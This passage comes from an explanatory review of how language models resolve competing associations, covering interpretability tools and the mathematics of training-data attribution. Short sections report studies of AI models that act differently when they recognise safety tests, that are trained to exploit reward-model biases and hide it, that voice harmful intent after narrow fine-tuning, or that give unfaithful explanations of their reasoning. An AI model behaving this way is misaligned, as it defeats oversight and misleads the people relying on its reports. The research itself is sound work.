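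A prompt can also contradict what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that larger ones were more likely to stick to the memorised answer. Models were also generally more likely to do so when the subject appeared often in training data.

### Popularity and other shortcuts

Associations can compete even when no two documents disagree. A model may have learned the lengths of two rivers from reliable pages, but also that one of them is famous. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion weights to compare things by ten numerical attributes, including river length, building height and city population. Separately, they asked the models for the numbers themselves.

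The models often gave answers that contradicted the numbers they had produced themselves. They would have done better if they had always followed those numbers, even though some were wrong. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B produced more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparisons.

To find out what influenced the comparisons, the researchers built a set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues. They divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1.25 could mean the model was 50% accurate in the first case and 40% in the second.

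The order in which the question mentioned the two things had the largest effect, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3 1.7B. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity, measured by page views, and about 1.05 to 1.15 for how closely a name was associated with words like "longest". The ratio for the model's own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models. For the smallest models, a simple formula using only the three surface cues (order, popularity and word association) predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

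Larger models were also more selective: they tended to rely on their own numbers when these were accurate and far apart, and on the surface cues when the numbers were unreliable. Writing out intermediate reasoning raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points. But in many of the examples Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. The study covered only outputs, so it can't show how the cues compete inside the model.

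### Selecting a kind of speaker

In the egg example, "stovetop" works as a clue to the kind of page the question might come from. Suppose all 19 pages with that word are American recipe sites and the other 81 are British cookbooks. If $q$ is the query and $s$ is a possible kind of source, then

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = \sum_s P(s \mid q)\, P(\text{answer} \mid s, q)$$

With no clue in the query, American sites have a weight of 0.19 and British cookbooks 0.81, so the probability of "twelve" is 0.19 × 0.79 + 0.81 × 0.06, or about 20%, as before. If an American spelling in the query raises the weight of the American sites to 0.5, the probability rises to about 43%. The spelling changes the answer by making American sources more likely, even though the query never mentions America.

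Sang Michael Xie and colleagues developed this idea in their 2021 paper *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as its topic and format, that shapes all of its text. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. This would explain how a few examples in a prompt can show a model what task to do without changing its weights. They proved that this inference works in a simplified mathematical setting and demonstrated it in small models trained on artificial text. It remains unclear how closely large models follow the same calculation.

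*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while training on the corpus, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, a helpful "Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character. In one strong version of the view, each post-training example is evidence about who is speaking, and it shifts weight toward the characters who would probably have written that reply.

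If this is right, a chatbot's answer depends on how often a claim appears in the kind of text a knowledgeable assistant might write, not on how often it appears in the whole corpus. A less common correction could then prevail over a common myth, even if post-training never mentioned the myth. The evidence for such an effect on disputed facts is thin, though, and *Memory vs. Context?* found that post-training shifted the balance between memorised answers and the prompt differently across model families.

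In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. The training had apparently made the model more likely to answer as if it were in that period, using its facts as well as its bird names. In other experiments, training a model to write insecure code made it express a desire to harm people, but not when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but insecure code suggests a malicious author only when nobody asked for it.

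Studies of models' internals also provide evidence. Researchers studying a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training found a feature that strongly controlled the change and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters and that existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that this evidence may be one-sided, because features carried over from the corpus may be easier to interpret than those created by post-training.

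Some of these results can be explained without a character. The bird names may have led the model to infer a date rather than a nineteenth-century speaker, which would fit the broader idea of a hidden concept just as well. Some mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, look unlike anything a person would write. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the model's limited ability to simulate the character, but this defence makes their view harder to test.

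Accounts differ on what post-training creates. The model might remain a neutral simulator, and all apparent goals might belong to the characters it simulates. Post-training might add a mechanism that switches between characters, perhaps to keep users engaged. Or the model might have goals of its own and only act out the Assistant, in which case understanding the character would not be enough to predict what the model does.

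One experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the simulator account, because the Assistant's preferences influenced text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The prompt was an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask a harmless probability question, and on tails, they would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across 50 variants.

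## Can the associations behind one answer be read inside the model?

Most of the experiments described so far began with a guess. Niwa and colleagues suspected that a year might affect the answer through the subject's name, so they blocked that path and checked how the answer changed. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave one particular answer often has no guess to test. They have only the activations, which are thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token and layer. Several newer tools try to turn those numbers into a list of concepts or a paragraph of English.

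### Splitting activations into features

Reading MLP neurons one at a time doesn't get very far, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by describing each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a simple version, it computes

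$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is a vector from the model, $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $d_i$ is that feature's direction, and $\hat{h}$ is the autoencoder's copy of $h$. Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second charges for every active feature, which pushes most of them to zero.

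Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the vector exactly with 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 units of the third alone, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours using the third direction alone because the penalty is lower.

The features start without names, so researchers look at the passages that activate each one most strongly and give it a label such as "Texas". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong. The list of active features can also be wrong, because it depends partly on the autoencoder and on the text its developers used to train it. If the toy dictionary had lacked its third direction, for example, the autoencoder would have represented the same vector with two features instead of one.

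### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features at one layer doesn't show which of them led to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, addressed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. It learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, so its features can stand in for those layers. To explain one answer, the researchers go through four steps:

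1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the features, keep the recorded attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the replacement falls short of the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the score of the answer.
4. They remove the features and links that contribute little, and group the remaining features by meaning.

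The result is an attribution graph. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate a group that favours naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together activate features that favour "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The graph also shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route.

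These findings describe the replacement model, which may not work the same way as the original. The researchers therefore intervened in Claude itself by pushing the activity of one group of features at a time below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals.

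They next ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a set of features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the later layers must have combined the state represented by the active features with the request for a capital.

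The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on Texas and how much on the shortcut when it answers "Austin" without the swap. Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic, because the procedure sets the effects on early features to the values the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

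The method can also handle queries closer to real requests. One describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about, and its top answer was visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. This comes close to showing which details of the query activated which association and whether that association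 affected the answer, the first things an inspector would ask.

### How often does this work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two, but the follow-up experiments take additional time.

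An attribution graph takes a model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what an attention head carried but not why the head attended to a particular position. This gap matters particularly for recall because, in the standard account, attention heads at the last position copy the requested attribute from the subject. For a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the graph did not show an important link between the idea of an opposite and the answer "large", because the link ran through the calculation of the attention patterns. The graphs also don't explain why a feature that might have changed the answer stayed inactive.

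When the graphs work, they fit the earlier evidence that recall adds up several contributions. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan make "basketball" more likely, and a separate route from the word "sport" makes sports in general more likely. Nearly every prompt the researchers examined had parallel routes like these, so naming a single association as the reason for an answer would usually leave something out.

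### Recognising a name

A model's answer also depends on whether it treats the subject as familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced some of the connections.

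Researchers invented a person called Michael Batkin. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, the model continued with "pickleball". This is a reasonable guess for a program that predicts text, because such a sentence normally ends with a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such an athlete.

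The graph for the chat version contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so the model declines by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names also activate it, and seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, so the model answers "basketball".

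Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name apparently random sports, including chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most effects required activity far above normal levels. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

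The same mechanism can lead to a wrong answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model said it could not confidently name a paper, and those features were inactive.

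Karpathy's name seems to have activated the model's familiarity features even though the requested fact wasn't available to it. The model then picked a paper that fits a deep learning researcher. Its associations between Karpathy, deep learning and that paper may all be accurate and supported by many documents, but no document needs to state the combination it produced. An inspector who found only those associations might think the answer was well founded. The familiarity features can show that the model answered because the name was familiar.

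However, they can't guarantee that the model has the fact, and a signal based on the name can't distinguish a fact the model never encoded from one it encoded but can't retrieve when asked this question.

### Translating activations into English

Features need labels, and attribution graphs need a trained reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that writes its own explanation. It consists of two further copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average error

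$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(V(h))\big\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes descriptions of activations, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that leads to an accurate reconstruction. The researchers report the result as

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what that guess would give. After training, the tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

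This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs did collapse into garbled text while their scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

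The descriptions still contain many false statements. One description from a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Another, from a couplet about a carrot, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the couplet. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

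Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that a false statement about the model's internal processing is much harder to catch than a false quotation, which anyone can check against the prompt. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one test for Claude Opus 4.6). A language model that only read the prompt would probably do well in all five settings, so these results don't show that the descriptions contain any information beyond what is in the prompt.

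A more convincing test changed the model's behaviour. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", descriptions of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. When they added enough of this difference, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

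Another case bears more directly on where an answer came from. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a tool for running code that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and its final answer drew more on that earlier result than on the tool's output. In the first section's terms, the answer came from the model's own calculation even though an external source was available. Abbas and colleagues could detect such cases only by changing the source and rerunning the model, whereas here the activations from a single run gave the first clue.

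Reading a conversation this way takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Running it on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

### The Jacobian lens

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to check which words an activation makes more likely. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the simplest version, the "logit lens", which sends a vector from an intermediate layer straight to the model's final step, skipping the remaining layers. This kind of translation produced words such as "Marvel" and "Stark" from the vector for "Iron Man". It becomes unreliable in earlier layers, where the model represents concepts differently.

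*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how a tiny change in each coordinate of one vector would change each coordinate of another. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

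The table shows how a change in the vector at position $t$ affects the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts, which removes much of what is specific to any one text. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

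When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the model outputs only "8". Replacing the spider component of the activations with an ant component changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this made the answer matching the new component the model's top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

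To test whether the spider component simply contained some of the answer "8", the researchers compared swapping that component with swapping the answer itself. The answer swaps took effect later, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the intermediate concept seems to affect the computation before the answer has formed.

A single component can also affect the answers to several questions. Replacing France with China in the same way changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Over a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, though, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

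The lens misses much of the model's activity. The researchers call the part of an activation that they can build from a few of these word directions the "J-space". It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, but the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. The two-step question about Dallas should therefore depend on the J-space, but "Michael Jordan plays" may not. Most of the recall experiments in the earlier sections used simple questions like the one about Jordan.

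A word on the list also may not influence the answer. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in that language, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish.

The lens can list a concept the model isn't using for the task, and it can also omit one the model is using. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to keep track of their length, and it broke its lines in about the right places while the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model for the line length, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer. An inspector therefore needs the swap as well as the list, and even then can only test concepts that appear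 in the list.

The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. The original averages over all positions, including some that add a lot of noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns a weight for each cluster, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed intermediate steps more reliably than the original. They present this as an early result. Even with better lists, researchers would still need to check whether the model used the concepts listed.

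### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask a chatbot how it got its answer or where it learned a fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and then how it had got 95. The model's explanation was the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the attribution graph showed one route estimating the sum and another using a memorised fact about numbers ending in 6 and 9 to get the last digit. The two then combined to give 95.

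The researchers suggest that the model learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them, and that its explanations imitate those in the training text, where people described their own methods. If so, when the model says it used the school method, it is repeating how people explain addition more than describing its own calculation.

In another test, the user suggested a final answer and asked the model to work through a problem that included the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would lead there, although its written steps looked like a calculation. Changing the suggested answer changed the steps to match. When an easy square root replaced the cosine, the model found the right value whatever the user suggested.

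A model can accurately report some of its current activations, mainly those that the Jacobian lens can also detect. In the Jacobian lens study, researchers told a model that they might have inserted a thought into its activations, then added the component for a word such as "lightning" while it was reading the question. The model named the right word in most trials. A 2025 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* also found evidence of introspection in language models.

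"Lightning" was in the activations when the model answered, but the training source of a fact may not be, as the experiment with tagged sources by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested. Even accurate introspection could not recover a source that has left no trace in the activations.

The model may still name Wikipedia as its source for Oasis's first gig because Wikipedia is a likely place for such a fact, much as it gave Karpathy a likely paper. It might also have learned that a particular book contains a particular claim, and name that book correctly. The book would then be a supporting document worth checking, but naming it would not show that it had influenced the answer. Even when given the sources, a model may cite a page it did not use, as Abbas and colleagues found. A model's account of its training sources is therefore weak evidence at best, useful mainly for suggesting where to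 look.

### Google DeepMind lowers its aims

Some researchers once hoped to explain neural networks completely, component by component. If that had worked, they could have routinely read the associations behind a single answer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose group had tried and failed to trace a model's knowledge of athletes' sports to individual neurons, no longer expects such a complete explanation. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team would now choose practical safety problems in current models and measure its progress on them.

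Sparse autoencoders had contributed to this change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and expected classifiers built on their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda's example of a better approach was work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers weakened an internal direction linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They did not need a full explanation of the model to do this.

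Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that faithfully describing even a fairly simple answer seems to require an enormous graph of causes, and they warned that a safety audit using their method could easily miss something important. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit two models before release, but its researchers try to confirm findings from the autoencoders' descriptions with independent methods before fully trusting them.

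These judgements are somewhat credible because they come from people who helped develop the methods. Nanda's, however, is about explaining whole models, and explaining a single answer is a narrower task. For Dallas and Austin, the features, the graph and the swaps all indicate an intermediate step through Texas. For an arbitrary question, a careful investigator can hope to find some of the associations and show that a few of them affect the answer. Ruling out others is much harder because the tools miss so much. Building models that are easier to read from the start is a separate line of research.

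### Why the tools don't name documents

A complete graph for Dallas would show how strongly features for Dallas activated features for Texas. But the strength of that link comes from the finished weights, which don't record how much each atlas, news report or football page contributed to it.

The displays can give the opposite impression because they often show each feature alongside passages of text. Researchers use these passages to work out what the feature responds to. Lindsey and colleagues took theirs from public datasets. A passage about Texas law may activate the feature strongly even if Claude never saw that passage in training.

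In one experiment, a tool identified a study described in a model's training texts. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented texts about a University of Oxford study that listed the biases of the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder for this model without giving it any of the invented texts, and some of its descriptions still mentioned the Oxford study. According to Anthropic, automated investigators with no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had this tool, and in less than 3% when they did not.

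However, the model had learned the study's name, as it would the name of a football club. The descriptions show that the model associated its habits with a study of that name, but not which of the invented texts created the association or how much the later training contributed. Tools of this kind also produce the names of sources that are not in the prompt, so a title in a description needs checking before anyone relies on it.

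Even so, a description of a model's activations can help researchers decide where to search in its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the first obvious cue in the message. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found examples like that in the training data. They could find them because they had the data and a good idea of what to look for. These examples explain the behavior convincingly, but measuring how much they contributed would require estimating what the model would have done without them.

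## How can one document's contribution to an answer be defined?

A document's contribution could mean its share of the weight changes behind an answer, or how the answer would differ if the document had been left out of training. Researchers haven't settled on one definition. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found that different families of methods capture notions of influence that only partly align. The share of weight changes has an exact formula, at least for a single layer.

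### An exact formula for one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Let $x_t$ be the layer's input at training step $t$, and let $e_t$ be the error signal, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by the step size and with its sign reversed. Gradient descent then adds $e_t x_t^\top$ to the matrix at each step, so the trained layer's output for a new input $x$ is

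$$W x = W_0 x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call the right-hand side the layer's dual form, and trace the idea to work from the 1960s. The left side needs only the finished weights and the right side needs every training input, but they always give the same output. In the dual form, each training example contributes its error signal, multiplied by how well its input matches the query.

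Suppose a toy layer has to choose between "ten" and "twelve" minutes. The first number in its input is 1 if the text mentions boiled eggs, and the second is 1 if it mentions a stovetop. A positive output means "twelve" and a negative one means "ten". The weights start at zero, the targets are 1 and −1, and each error signal is half the gap between the target and the current output. Three pages train the layer in the order shown:

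| Training page | $x_t$ | $e_t$ | Contribution to "How long do I boil an egg?", $x = (1, 0)$ | Contribution to the same question with "on the stovetop", $x = (1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stovetop rice, twelve minutes | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Stovetop egg, twelve minutes | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Boiled egg, ten minutes | (1, 0) | −0.625 | 1 × −0.625 = −0.625 | 1 × −0.625 = −0.625 |
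| Output | | | −0.375 ("ten") | 0.375 ("twelve") |

The error signals are the same for both questions. Adding "on the stovetop" changes only the matches, so the rice page now contributes and the weight of the stovetop egg page doubles. If a query's input were at right angles to every training input, all the matches would be zero and training would have no effect on the output.

Irie and colleagues recorded the inputs to each layer while training small networks, including 384,000 inputs per layer for one that recognises handwritten digits. When they showed it a 6, some training images of a 0 matched as strongly as the best-matching 6s. Adding up the matches by digit was more informative. Among images the network classified correctly, the correct digit had the largest total in the last layer 84.7% of the time.

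They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text. For a sentence about a warship that began "Her principal role", the best matches were similarly structured sentences from articles about other warships. A similar sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. These comparisons left out the error signals, so they show which texts the layer matched but not whether those texts made a particular word more or less likely.

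The dual form also helps explain how training on new material can make a network forget earlier material. When the researchers trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Every term from the digit images was still in the sum, but the clothing images had added new terms. In one case, an image of a 1 also matched pictures of dresses, which had the label 3, and the network answered "3".

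This method requires a recording of the training run, so it can't analyse a model whose training wasn't recorded. It also covers only one layer at a time. In a deep network, the layers below produce $x$, and training documents shaped those layers too.

### From one layer to a whole network

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended the idea to whole networks. Let $y(x)$ be the network's output for input $x$ (a single number, for simplicity) and $\theta$ its weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta y(x)$ lists how much the output would change with a small change in each weight. A training step on example $x_i$ moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta y(x_i)$, and this move changes the output for the query in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

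$$y(x) = y_0(x) + \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_\theta y(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta y(x_i)\, dt$$

Here $y_0$ is the untrained network and the integral runs over training. The path kernel $K$ measures how similar the example is to the query. Two texts are similar in this sense if weight changes that affect the output for one also affect the output for the other, even if they have few words in common. The coefficient $a_i$ is roughly how much correction the example still needed, averaged over training, with more weight on the moments when it was most similar to the query.

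A kernel machine is an older kind of model that stores its training examples and compares each query with them. Domingos concluded that a trained network is approximately a kernel machine and that its weights are a "superposition" of the training examples. Critics have raised three main objections.

The first objection is that the formula holds only for infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) found that steps of realistic size cause significant errors, and derived an exact version that averages the query's gradient along each step the network actually took. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended the result to Adam and other widely used training algorithms. This extended version describes the average output over random choices of training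 batches, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. These results largely answer the objection, at least in theory.

The second is that $a_i$ depends on the query, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas an ordinary kernel machine gives each stored example one fixed coefficient. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that only the rate at which the output changes at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. This weakens the claim that networks are kernel machines, but it matters less for attribution, because the product $a_i K(x, x_i)$ still gives each example a definite contribution to each answer. However, a document's importance has to be calculated separately for each query.

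The third, and the most serious for attribution, is that the similarity measure depends on the weights at each moment, which training on other documents has shaped. Guo and colleagues describe the measure as changing during training and becoming dependent on the data. Suppose a set of cookery pages teaches the model that "hard-boiled" and "boiled solid" mean the same thing. A later page about eggs "boiled solid" may then get a large term for a question about hard-boiled eggs, although it would have had little effect without the earlier pages. The formula correctly records what each page added during the actual training run, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a given page.

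### Removal and retraining

In the toy layer, subtracting a page's contribution gives a different result from retraining without the page. For the plain egg question, the rice page contributes 0, so subtracting it leaves the output at −0.375. But if the layer trains without the rice page, the error signals of the other two pages become 0.5 and −0.75, and the output changes to −0.25. For the stovetop question, subtracting the rice page's 0.5 from the total gives −0.125, which would change the answer to "ten". Retraining without the page gives 0.25, so the answer is still "twelve". Without the rice page, the layer has more left to learn from the stovetop egg page, and that page's larger error signal makes up for much of the lost contribution.

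Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from this second notion and ask how a model's predictions would change without a given training example. If $L(q, \theta)$ is the loss on a query and its answer, and $\theta_{-z}$ are the weights after training without document $z$, then

$$\text{Influence}(z, q) = L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta)$$

If the influence is positive, removing the document raises the loss and makes the answer less probable, so the document supported the answer.

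Retraining on the same corpus usually gives a slightly different model, because the starting weights and the order of the data change. The difference between a model trained with the document and one trained without it therefore reflects both the document's effect and chance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose comparing the whole range of models that training could produce with and without the document.

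The simplest version takes the average loss over many training runs that leave the document out and subtracts the average over runs that include it. But an average can miss important effects. In one small experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing a data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

Randomness affects estimates as well as retraining. *f-INE* (2025) reports that several standard methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

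### Estimating the effect of removal

Measuring a document's influence directly would require at least one full retraining per document, which is infeasible for a large language model. An influence function, a technique from statistics, instead estimates that influence from the trained model.

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ documents. At that point the slope of the average loss is zero, because the pulls of all the documents balance. Removing $z$ takes away its pull, which is $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z)$, and the weights move by some small amount $\delta$ until the remaining pulls balance again. For a small move, the slope of the average loss changes by $H\delta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The new balance is therefore at

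$$H\delta = \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The loss on the query changes by roughly its own slope times this move:

$$L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

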